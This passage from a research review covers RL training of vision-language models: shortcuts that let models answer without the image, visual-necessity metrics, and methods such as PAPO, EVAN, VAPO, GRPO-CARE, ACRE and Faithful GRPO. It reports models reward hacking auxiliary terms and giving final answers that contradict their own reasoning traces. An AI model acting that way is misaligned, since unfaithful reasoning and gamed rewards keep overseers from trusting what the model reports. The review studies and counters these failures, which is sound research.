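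The last column shows that the gains almost vanish without images at test, but they need not have come from images in training. To solve a geometry problem, a model has to read the diagram and then work out the answer from what it read. Suppose it reads half the diagrams correctly and solves 40% of those problems, for an accuracy of 20%. Blind training cannot improve the reading, but it might raise the 40% to 70%, which would raise accuracy with images to 35%. If the images are removed at test and the model guesses what the diagram shows correctly only 10% of the time, the same improvement raises accuracy only from 4% to 7%.

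A model can earn some reward without seeing the image because the question's text sometimes gives enough information and guesses sometimes succeed. The untrained 3B model was right 9% of the time when a gray canvas replaced the image. Training then reinforces the choice of formula, the arithmetic and the clearly stated answer in the successful rollouts. Part of the gain comes from stating answers more clearly, since the program could not extract an answer from 104 of the untrained model's 601 responses. On the other 497 questions, training on gray canvases still produced half the gain of normal training.

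In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in physics, even though they had tried to select training questions that needed their images. They used GPT-5-mini to pick about 8,000 questions and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them with either the real images or black ones (blind training). Each test problem came in four versions, with progressively more of the same information moved from the text into the image. On the text-only version, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.3% with normal training and 20.9% with blind training. On the version where even the question was handwritten in the image, accuracy rose from 6.4% to 10.8% with normal training and 13.0% with blind training, so blind training did slightly better on both.

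The gap between text-only and all-image accuracy grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 with normal training and 7.9 with blind training. It should have narrowed if training had mainly improved the use of images. Some of the growth is expected, since gaps in points tend to widen when all scores rise. But all-image accuracy also fell as a share of text-only accuracy, from 65% to 59% with normal training and 62% with blind training.

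The gains from training without images depended on the text. When Xiang and colleagues blacked out the images and deleted a quarter of the training text, the 4B model still gained about 27 points on MathVerse, a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams. When they deleted all the text, the gain was close to zero. A question may be impossible to answer without its image, but thousands of such questions still share templates, answer options and typical answer ranges, and a filter that checks questions one at a time can miss these patterns. Real images did help in some cases, and normal training was clearly better for the 4B model on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench.

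Much larger models also do worse when a problem's information is in the image rather than the text. On the same problems, GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4% in the text-only version to 53.0% in the all-image version, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74.0% to 46.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 4.5 points, and 100 Chinese high-school students lost none. Averaged over 15 models, the largest drop came when labels and quantities moved from the text into the diagram. Newer versions of these models have since been released. The scores do not show whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

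### Measuring whether a question needs its image

A question has visual necessity if it is impossible to answer correctly without the image. The obvious test is to compare a model's accuracy with and without images, but guessing distorts the result. On BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark of visual perception, the untrained 3B model scored 0.493 with images and 0.409 without, so it seemed to keep 83% of its accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 0.377. *Same Reward, Different Skills* therefore subtracts the chance level $c$ from both scores:

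$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

The corrected figure is 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, although their uncorrected ratios are almost the same (85% for MathVerse). The model can therefore do much more of MathVerse than of BLINK without the image.

The same audit found a weakness in ViRL39K, a training set from the *VL-Rethinker* project that many later studies use. On its free-form questions, where the audit team set chance accuracy at zero, the open model Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy without images and InternVL3-9B kept 49%. A model rewarded for correct answers to such questions therefore has plenty of room to improve without using the images.

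An average like this does not show whether a particular answer depended on the image. For that, the team used pairs of images that differ in one fact. In one pair, eight labelled points lie on a coordinate grid, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first image the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, K8 has moved to (6, −1), so the answer is 6. The question and the other points are the same. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly:

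$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b},$$

where $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 for a correct answer to the first and second image of pair $j$, and 0 otherwise. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer will answer −1 twice or 6 twice, or be wrong twice, so it cannot solve the pair.

The wording can also give more or less help. The easiest version names K8 and marks it with an arrow, so the model only has to read a value. A harder version names K8 without the arrow, so the model has to locate it first. The hardest asks only about "the lowest point", which the model has to identify, locate and read. The team calls this last skill "discovery".

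The team used separate sets of pairs to test which skills the geometry training had improved in the 3B model. Accuracy at reading a marked value rose by 0.143 after training with real images and by 0.138 after training with gray canvases. Accuracy at locating a named point rose by only 0.018 with real images, which was not statistically significant, and fell by 0.028 with gray canvases. The training had mostly taught the model to report a value that was already marked, and the model learned this almost as well from gray canvases as from real images.

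### Losing the ability to find things

With longer training, the 3B model became worse at locating named points than it had been at the start. The table shows two training runs of 400 steps each on Geometry3K, both with real images throughout.

| Step | Benchmark accuracy | Pairs solved when locating a named point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 and 0.428 | 0.477 and 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 and 0.496 | 0.450 and 0.447 |
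| 400 | 0.436 and 0.453 | 0.407 and 0.413 |

Someone watching only the benchmark would have seen a large and lasting improvement. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, the number of correct answers rose by only three, but 137 of the 601 answers switched between right and wrong.

The cause is uncertain. Compared with the 100-step runs, these runs were longer, used unfiltered questions, added a format reward and updated the vision encoder. Changes to the encoder may be part of the cause, but they cannot be all of it. The three 3B models trained on gray canvases had frozen encoders, yet each lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved and gained only about half as many. They lost mostly the same pairs. All three models were wrong on 40 of the images in those pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. Models trained on real images often made the same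 errors, so the gray canvases did not cause them. The training questions or the reward seem to have caused these shared errors.

The loss is also not inevitable, since the 7B model became slightly better at locating named points after 100 steps on real images, with a gain of 0.035. The team did not report a 400-step run at that size, so it is unclear whether larger models are unaffected or only develop the loss later.

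### Questions that require looking

The team changes the training questions and keeps the algorithm the same, as the Qwen team did with its chained observations. Each question must require the image, and the model must already answer it correctly some of the time, so that groups of sampled answers contain both right and wrong ones. To check both conditions, the team sampled 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without. In the new training set, only 133 of the 46,080 answers sampled without the image were correct. On 93% of the questions, the image raised the success rate, and the model with the image was right on some attempts and wrong on others.

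The training set contained 2,880 questions about computer-generated plots with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate of a point described only by a relation, such as being the lowest, and half asked for that point's label. The team also varied the pairs so that the model had to follow relevant changes and ignore the rest. In some pairs the target moved, in some a different point became the target, and in some the image changed without affecting the answer. The reward weighted correctness and format equally.

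The main test used plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training. The 7B model's discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and 0.875 after 100. With a gray canvas at test, accuracy was zero. The team also repeated the first 30 steps of training with gray canvases and tested those models on real images. Over four runs, accuracy fell by 0.033 on average, compared with a rise of 0.321 for training on real images. Blind training had recovered much of the gain on Geometry3K but recovered essentially none here.

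That comparison has a weakness, because the blind-trained models got almost no answers right and so had little reward to learn from. Another control addresses this by keeping the real images and adding a caption of each one to the prompt. From the captions, the untrained model could answer about half of the discovery questions in training. By step 30 of training with captions, the model got 97% to 99% of its answers right and so earned nearly full reward. But when it was tested with images alone, its accuracy had risen by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 after training without captions. Even with captions at test, its accuracy was at most 0.655. This fits the rule that training strengthens whatever succeeds more often than average, since finding the point gave less advantage where reading the caption was enough.

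The vision encoder stayed frozen in these runs, so a given picture produced the same image tokens before and after training. The improvement came from how the language model used those tokens. The training reward passed 0.97 of its maximum by step 13, but discovery accuracy on plots with 12 and 20 points rose until step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have lost part of the improvement.

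So far the remedy has worked only on synthetic coordinate plots. The skill carried over to another set of plots, made before the training set, where accuracy at locating named points rose from 0.768 to 0.948. Accuracy at reading marked values in a different style of plot improved by at most 0.053, and the model could already solve nearly all of the table questions. None of these tests used photographs. Visual necessity is easy to guarantee when a program places every point, but for ordinary photographs someone would first have to measure it.

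Training on plots alone also lowered accuracy on 4,239 ordinary questions from ViRL39K, from 0.509 to 0.419, mostly because of multiple-choice questions. A mixture with one-third plot questions avoided this drop, scoring 0.519, and kept over 80% of the discovery gain on 20-point plots. Training on ordinary questions alone scored higher on them, at 0.548, but did not improve discovery. Each mixture had only one run, so small differences between them may be noise.

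### Penalizing answers that ignore the video

A different approach keeps the questions and lowers the reward when an answer does not seem to depend on the visual input. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, varied the strength of such a penalty while training Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos. The reward was

$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the video's frames are in random order. The idea is that a model that watches the video should notice that its order has changed.

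Xu measured reliance on shortcuts as the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling, using a separate set of five-option questions. Without a penalty, this share stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 until step 16, then rose to about 0.91 within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. The table lists the values at which the runs settled.

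| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The timing of the penalty also mattered. With $\lambda = 1$ from the start, the share rose to about 0.89 before falling. Xu also took three checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with $\lambda = 1$. Starting before the rise brought the share down to 0.60, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 when starting during it and 0.78 to 0.88 when starting afterwards. A penalty therefore seems to work better before the habit has formed, although Xu did only one run for each starting point.

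The fall in accuracy from 0.82 to 0.55 is harder to interpret. Xu attributes it to the loss of correct answers that the model had reached without using the video. But shuffling leaves every frame intact, and some questions, such as what colour a car is, do not depend on the order of the frames. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct and well-formatted answer to such a question earns 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the penalty can teach the model to give wrong answers.

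The last two columns of the table suggest that this may have happened. Correct answers that changed with shuffling rose from 4% of questions without the penalty to 17% at $\lambda = 2$, which is consistent with more attention to time. Correct answers that did not change fell by 40 percentage points. But the penalty used the same shuffling as the measurement, so lowering the measured share was also the most direct way for the model to avoid the penalty. The study gives good evidence that a model's sensitivity to its input can change abruptly during training, and weaker evidence that this penalty made the model use the video better. Xu tested only one model and one type of penalty.

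### Comparing intact and masked images

PAPO, short for perception-aware policy optimization, leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to the training objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, began by reading 200 wrong answers from a 3B model trained with GRPO, and traced 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method takes each rollout and compares how likely its words are with the full image $I$ and with a copy $I_{\text{mask}}$ in which, typically, 60% of the patches are blank. The objective, which training tries to increase, is

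$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big] - \eta_1 H - \eta_2 H_{\text{mask}}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)$ is the probability of the rollout $o$ given the question and the image. The KL term pushes the model to behave differently with the full image than with the masked one, whereas the usual KL penalty limits drift. $H$ and $H_{\text{mask}}$ measure how spread out the model's word probabilities are in the two cases, and the last two terms keep both low.

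The team estimates the divergence as $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is a word's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked image. Words equally likely with and without the mask contribute nothing, words three times as likely with the full image contribute 0.90, and words a third as likely contribute 0.43. The term therefore rewards the model whenever the image changes its word probabilities, even if it misreads the image. Only the ordinary reward for correct answers encourages it to read the image correctly.

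On eight benchmarks, one of which was also scored on a vision-heavy subset, average accuracy rose from 47.9% with GRPO to 49.9% with PAPO at 3B, and from 58.8% to 61.7% at 7B. About three-fifths of the 7B gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Without it, the average gain was 1.3 points. The reported 17.5% relative improvement over DAPO at 7B compares PAPO with a DAPO run that had collapsed during training. PAPO also made 30.5% fewer perception errors in the team's count, which is more direct evidence that the term affects perception, as intended.

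The added term can become a target for reward hacking, because a KL divergence has no upper limit. With $\gamma = 0.02$ and no control on $H$, the 7B model collapsed and filled its traces with unrelated words. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3B model's average dropped to 34.4% even with controls on $H$. Masking the whole image also made a collapse more likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fully black image encourages the model to respond to the presence of a picture regardless of its content.

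PAPO applies the same pressure to every word, including words such as "therefore" that have no reason to depend on the picture. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring What Matters*, make the comparison for each token, using

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, I_{\text{mask}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, I, y_{<t})}.$$

A token with a probability of 0.6 with the full image and 0.2 with the masked one scores 0.67. The method raises the advantage of tokens that the image supports and lowers that of the others, adjusting for each token's influence on later tokens. It never changes the advantage's sign, so a wrong answer cannot get a positive advantage by depending on the image.

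### Learning from answers without the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, use masked images to produce wrong answers to learn from. Their method, EVAN, first finds training examples in which the image matters. It compares the average log-probability $\ell$ of a response's tokens with the real image and with a blank one:

$$s = \frac{\ell(I) - \ell(I_{\text{blank}})}{-\ell(I_{\text{blank}})}.$$

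If the average is −0.5 with the image and −2 without it, the score is 0.75, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. EVAN selects 20% of the examples, favouring high scores while keeping a range of subjects. It then blacks out the half of the patches in each selected image that most affect the score.

During training, the model answers these questions with both the intact and the damaged image. EVAN picks one wrong answer to the damaged image and keeps it only if it is reasonably likely under the intact image and no longer than the normal responses. It then adds this answer to the update as if the model had given it while looking at the intact image, with a negative advantage:

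$$A_{\text{extra}} = -\min_i |A_i|.$$

In the earlier example of counting blue cups, where the advantages were +1.22 and −0.82, the extra answer would get −0.82. The update makes the model less likely to give that answer when the evidence is available. Using the smallest advantage in the group keeps the extra answer from dominating the update. Without this limit, training became unstable.

EVAN made small but consistent gains over DAPO runs on the same models, raising average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 50.3% to 51.6% at 3B, from 56.5% to 57.9% at 7B and from 71.9% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. In controls, the 3B model scored 50.7% when the extra answers came from the intact image, 50.8% with random masking and 50.9% with a fully black image, so removing the relevant evidence added about 0.7 to 0.9 points.

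Liu and colleagues also tested the released PAPO models, which scored 49.0% at 3B and 56.2% at 7B, slightly below plain DAPO at both sizes. The training recipes differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PAPO's added term, but it suggests that a well-tuned baseline can achieve much of what a more elaborate objective does.

### Keeping the image in use as traces grow

The need for the image may also change within a single response. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three reasoning VLMs at different points in their traces and made them answer at once. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off, and on two benchmarks of visual detail it fell by more than 2% from its peak. GPT-5 classified the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, as 55% perception errors and 33% logic errors. Many of the perception errors disappeared at some earlier stopping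 point, but this overstates the benefit of stopping earlier, because a model with several chances to answer will sometimes be right by luck.

Tian and colleagues call the cause visual forgetting. As the trace grew, the model gave a smaller share of its attention (the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token) to the image. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer trace contains more text to attend to. Reinserting the image at four points in the trace raised accuracy by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning, which is stronger evidence for this explanation.

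Their training method, VAPO (vision-anchored policy optimization), tests the model's perception along the way. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each image without seeing the question. The program cuts each trace at 20 random points, adds a claim at each cut and checks whether the model judges it correctly. With $s_k = 1$ for a correct judgement at position $a_k$ in a trace of $T$ tokens, the perception reward is

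$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp(1.5\,a_k/T),$$

so a check at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{perc}},$$

with the last term included only if the final answer is correct. Otherwise the model could raise its perception score by barely reasoning at all.

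GRPO can magnify the effect of the perception term despite its weight of only 0.1, as it does with the format reward. Suppose all five rollouts for a question are correct and well formatted, with perception scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The weighted perception term then differs by at most 0.02 between rollouts, but the advantages range from +1.12 to −1.12. Groups that would otherwise give no training signal now train perception, but GRPO also magnifies differences that come from the random choice of claims.

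The 7B model averaged 51.1% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for the best earlier open model of its size, and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 59.9%. The earlier models were trained on different data, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference. Average accuracy also rose as the number of checks increased from zero, which is ordinary GRPO, to 20, and this is more direct evidence that the reward helps. However, the reward does not measure whether the trace describes the image accurately, so a model could judge every inserted claim correctly and still misdescribe the image in its own reasoning. Other methods therefore reward true descriptions directly.

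## When the reasoning trace and the answer disagree

Sometimes a model's reasoning leads to one answer but the model gives another. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) describe a 7B model they trained with the usual reward for correctness and format. On one question about a picture, the model's trace concluded that the answer was "lamp", but the model answered "box", which was correct. On another question, it counted two giraffes in the trace but correctly answered three.

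In training, both responses would have earned the full reward, while answers that followed the traces would have earned only the formatting reward. The answer can depart from the trace because the model can still use the image tokens when it writes the answer.

### How often it happens

To measure consistency, researchers usually show a judge the trace and the answer, without the image, and ask whether the answer follows. Kancheti and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do this for seven spatial reasoning benchmarks with about 6,300 questions. They found that 26.1% of responses were inconsistent, according to the paper's results tables and conclusion (the abstract gives 24.5%). The rate was 57.1% on MindCube, where questions involve several images of a scene, and 44.0% on OmniSpatial. The judge was also told to count traces with ambiguous endings as inconsistent, so some of these cases are not clear contradictions.

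Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of inconsistent responses also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. Two models from other teams also gave inconsistent responses, TreeVGR in 26.0% of cases and ViGoRL in 16.2%, even though both were trained to tie their reasoning to regions of the image.

Other scores in the study suggest a cause. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.2% on the seven benchmarks when it answered directly, but 59.7% when prompted to reason first. If the model is right more often when it reads the answer straight off the image than when it follows its trace, rewarding correct answers will train it to ignore the trace more often. This is an inference from the averages, and nobody has tested it directly on these models.

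*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate of disagreement in video. Its benchmark, SEED-Bench-R1, tests whether a model can work out what a person should do next in first-person videos of everyday tasks. GRPO raised a 7B model's accuracy from 38.4% to 52.3% on videos set in kitchens like those in the training data. But GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one case the model suggested moving the ball to the golf tee in its trace, then answered "hit ball with club". This test is stricter than checking whether the trace and the answer reach the same conclusion, so the figure is not directly comparable with the one for spatial reasoning.

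*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect. It compares a 7B model after imitation training with the same model after GRPO. Consistency fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a video benchmark. Human experts also found lower consistency after GRPO, but they read only 50 responses per benchmark, and the difference was three responses on one benchmark and two on the other.

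A model can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found this in 18.4% of Video-R1-7B's responses on MMVU, while only 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a right answer. During training, GRPO would give a negative weight to the correct reasoning in the first group.

### Stopping and misleading the trace

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a study from Apple, interfered with the traces as well as reading them. They took five open reasoning models, all made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and gave them mostly simple questions about counting and spatial relations. They used three tests:

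- **Stop-Think** replaces the trace with an empty remark that the final answer comes next, so that the model has to answer at once.
- **Wrong-Think** begins the trace with a false statement, such as that the lamp is not above the table, and lets the model continue from there.
- **Wrong-Caption** puts a similar false statement in the prompt, as a caption for the image.

Stopping the trace made little difference to accuracy. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.2. However, the models' answers became less certain in every case the team measured, so the traces had made the models more confident without making them reliably more accurate.

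False statements did much more damage, whether in the trace or the caption. An uninformative caption ("This is an image.") barely affected accuracy and a true one raised it, so the models were responding to the content of the added text. When the trace began with a false statement, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker gave almost no probability to the correct option. Adding "But I think" after the false statement restored much of that probability, which suggests that the models could still find the right answer.

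The effect extended beyond multiple-choice questions to a task where the model draws a box around a described object. A false start about the object's position reduced the overlap between SpaceR's boxes and the correct ones by 80%, while a false caption reduced it by 39%. For Video-R1, the false caption did more harm, reducing the overlap by 52%, compared with 19% for the false start about position.

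Some models stayed fairly accurate when their reasoning trace began with a false statement, but these models also tended to be the least consistent, even on unmodified questions. A model can recover by correcting the false statement in its trace, as Vision-R1 did on a question about a boat and some potted plants. It can also leave the error uncorrected and answer from the image. SpaceR's trace, for example, began with a false statement and concluded that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture, but the model then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

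These findings depend on the judge, which was Qwen3-32B, a text model. Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with two other models, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. Eight people also graded 600 responses, with three people grading each one, and were unanimous on 554. Qwen3-32B agreed with the human majority 91.8% of the time. It was somewhat stricter, calling 34.7% of the responses inconsistent, compared with 29.2% for the human majority. People and models therefore seem able to judge consistency fairly reliably, although a single judge may overstate the rate of inconsistency by several percentage points.

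The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, rewarding correct answers and format. Accuracy rose, but consistency generally fell. Adding 2,100 geometry questions raised accuracy further but did not stop consistency from falling.

In another run, they attached a hint to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The hints were captions or openings for the trace. Half were true and half false, so that the model could not learn to treat them all as false. This training brought accuracy under false captions close to its normal level but helped less with false openings, and consistency still declined. Results sometimes varied more between random seeds than between training sets, so small differences between these runs mean little.

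Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were less easily misled and much more consistent, but they still made some of the same errors. When a caption said that a picture of four bananas contained none, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four in its trace, then treated the question as a logic puzzle and answered zero.

The comparison with open models is not exact. Zhao and colleagues could not insert text into the closed models' traces, so they instructed the models to begin their traces with it. The closed models also reason privately before writing a response, so they may have known the answer when they wrote the visible trace, which would make it easier to keep the two consistent. Still, the results suggest that reasoning about images does not inevitably produce the inconsistency seen in open 7B models.

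### What such tests show about causal faithfulness

The tests come from earlier work on text models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the traces of a 175B-parameter model in four ways and checked the effect on its answers. They cut the trace short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the beginning, or replaced the whole trace with rows of dots. The dots did not raise accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording made little difference, so the specific wording probably did not carry hidden information.

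The effect of cutting the trace varied widely by task. Having the full trace instead of none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Larger models tended to depend less on their traces. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, cites a more recent finding by Jia and Mu that models follow a corrupted step less after post-training for reasoning.

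Stop-Think resembles cutting off the whole trace, and Wrong-Think resembles inserting a mistake. Such tests can show that a trace did not determine an answer. SpaceR wrote that the apples were at the top but answered "bottom right", so something other than the stated reasoning must have produced the answer.

It is harder to show that a trace did determine an answer. If inserting a false start into the trace changes the answer, the text clearly has an effect, though not necessarily through the steps it describes. The model also did not write that text and might use its own reasoning differently. Lanham and colleagues intended each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and did not treat passing it as proof that a trace is faithful.

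Unchanged accuracy under Stop-Think is also weak evidence that the trace had no influence. Reasoning improved the accuracy of Lanham and colleagues' model by only one point on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, yet the model's answers depended on the trace more there than on any other task except algebra. The trace changed many answers, but it made about as many wrong as it made right.

Disagreement between the trace and the answer is good evidence that the stated reasoning did not produce the answer. Agreement is only weak evidence that it did, because the model may have settled on the answer first. Zhao and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness", but they say they mean only this agreement.

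### GRPO-CARE: a bonus from a slowly changing copy

Chen and colleagues' remedy gives extra reward to correct answers that seem likely given the trace. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model samples several rollouts, which earn the usual rewards for correctness and format.
2. The algorithm keeps the correct ones.
3. A reference model reads the question, the video and each of these traces. The algorithm records the probability that the reference model gives to the rollout's answer, up to a maximum of 0.95.
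4. A rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 if its probability is above the average for the correct rollouts, or at most 0.01 below it.
5. GRPO updates the model using the total rewards, without a KL penalty.

Suppose four of five rollouts are correct, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. After the cap, the average is 0.71, so the first two exceed it and get the bonus. Ignoring format, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.91, +0.91, 0, 0 and −1.83. With the bonus, a correct answer whose trace matches poorly gets no reinforcement, and if all the rollouts are correct, that answer gets a negative advantage.

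The reference model also receives the video, so it may give the right answer a high probability even without the trace. Comparing rollouts within a group helps because they share the same video and question, which means differences in probability come mainly from the traces.

The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, its weights move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones. After 1,000 steps, its weights would still be an average in which the original weights count for about 61%, so it cannot quickly start ignoring the trace if the model in training does.

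The table gives accuracy on three sets of questions, which become less and less like the training videos, and consistency as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training | Similar kitchens | New kitchens | New settings and tasks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus if the reference model answers correctly from the trace | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
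| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

About half of the improvement in consistency came from dropping the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues explain that traces are much longer than answers, so the penalty mostly keeps the trace from changing while the answer changes. The penalty may have contributed to inconsistency, but it cannot be the only cause, because consistency still fell when Zhao and colleagues trained without it.

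The most consistent variant was also less accurate than GRPO-CARE on all three sets. It made the reference model write a new answer from each trace and gave a bonus if that answer was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling those answers.

### ACRE: shuffling the options

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, makes the model answer each multiple-choice question twice. The model first writes a trace and an answer. ACRE then shuffles the options and has the model answer again, given the same trace. If the model picked an option for its content, it should pick the same one wherever it appears after the shuffle.

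The table shows the reward for each outcome with the best settings, leaving out the extra terms for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Ordinary reward | Reward with ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

When the first answer is right, agreement adds only 0.1. The largest change relative to the case where both answers are right is the 0.9 credit for a response that was wrong at first but right after shuffling. This credit protects some sound traces that ordinary GRPO would penalize because the model picked the wrong option at the end.

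In an ablation on MMVU, the team raised the bonus for one right answer out of two from 0.9 to 1, which removed the penalty for disagreeing when the first answer was right. The model scored 64.5%, compared with 65.6% for the best setting and 60.8% for GRPO, so most of the gain over GRPO on that benchmark did not depend on penalizing such disagreements. The 0.3 reward for repeating the same mistake is debatable because it favors wrong responses that are consistent. Removing it lowered the score to 64.3%, and raising it to 0.5 lowered the score to 62.9%.

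ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematical ones, compared with GRPO on the same 9,200 questions. Judged consistency rose from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. In a timing comparison on video questions, training took 24% more GPU time. The increase was limited because the model writes only a new answer the second time, not a new trace.

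The share of MMVU answers that survived shuffling rose from 49.8% to 74.6%. This measure is a weaker test of the link between trace and answer than it may seem. If a trace ends with "the answer is C", a model that follows it will choose C again after shuffling. C is now probably a different option, so the model will probably fail the test because it followed its trace. A model that ignores the trace and reads the right answer from the video both times passes and earns the full bonus. ACRE does clearly discourage dependence on the letter or position of an option.

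### Faithful GRPO: consistency as a constraint

Kancheti and colleagues require the model to meet a minimum standard of consistency while it maximizes the ordinary reward. Their method, Faithful GRPO, sets three such standards, each based on a separate score.

The consistency score is 1 if a judge that reads only the text decides that the answer follows from the trace, and 0 otherwise. The second score measures how accurately the trace describes the image. A program splits the trace into sentences and discards those that make no visual claim, such as "Let me think". A judge that sees the image then marks each remaining sentence as correct or incorrect, and the score is the share that are correct. For example, if a trace has one planning sentence and four visual claims, three of them correct, it scores 0.75.

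The third score is for traces that give the coordinates of boxes around objects. The program finds the best pairing of these boxes with the reference boxes and scores each pair with a version of IoU that also includes the distance between centres and the shape of the boxes. It then divides the total by the number of predicted or reference boxes, whichever is larger, so both missing and extra boxes lower the score. Only some of the training questions have reference boxes.

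Training then maximizes the expected task reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[R_C] \ge 0.95, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_S] \ge 0.95, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_G] \ge 0.7,$$

where $R_C$ is consistency, $R_S$ the share of true sentences and $R_G$ the box score. Each constraint $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$, called a Lagrange multiplier, which changes after every batch:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar c_k).$$

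Here $\tau_k$ is the required minimum and $\bar c_k$ the batch's average score, and the algorithm keeps $\lambda_k$ between 0 and 5. If the required minimum is 95% and 75% of the responses in a batch are consistent, the weight on consistency rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. A hundred such batches would double it from its starting value of 1. Once consistency exceeds 95%, the weight falls and the other goals count for more.

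The algorithm averages consistency and sentence accuracy over correct answers only. Otherwise the model could meet the standards by giving wrong answers with coherent, well-grounded traces. For example, a batch of 100 responses might have 60 correct answers, 45 of them with consistent traces, and 40 wrong answers, all with consistent traces. Consistency over the whole batch would be 85%, and the model could raise it by replacing inconsistent correct answers with consistent wrong ones. Consistency over the correct answers would be 75%, and consistent wrong answers wouldn't count toward it.

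The model seems to have learned to give answers that follow from its traces even when those answers are wrong. The final inconsistency rate of 1.7% covers both right and wrong answers, and about a third of the answers were wrong. Even if every inconsistent response had a wrong answer, about 95% of the wrong answers still followed from their traces.

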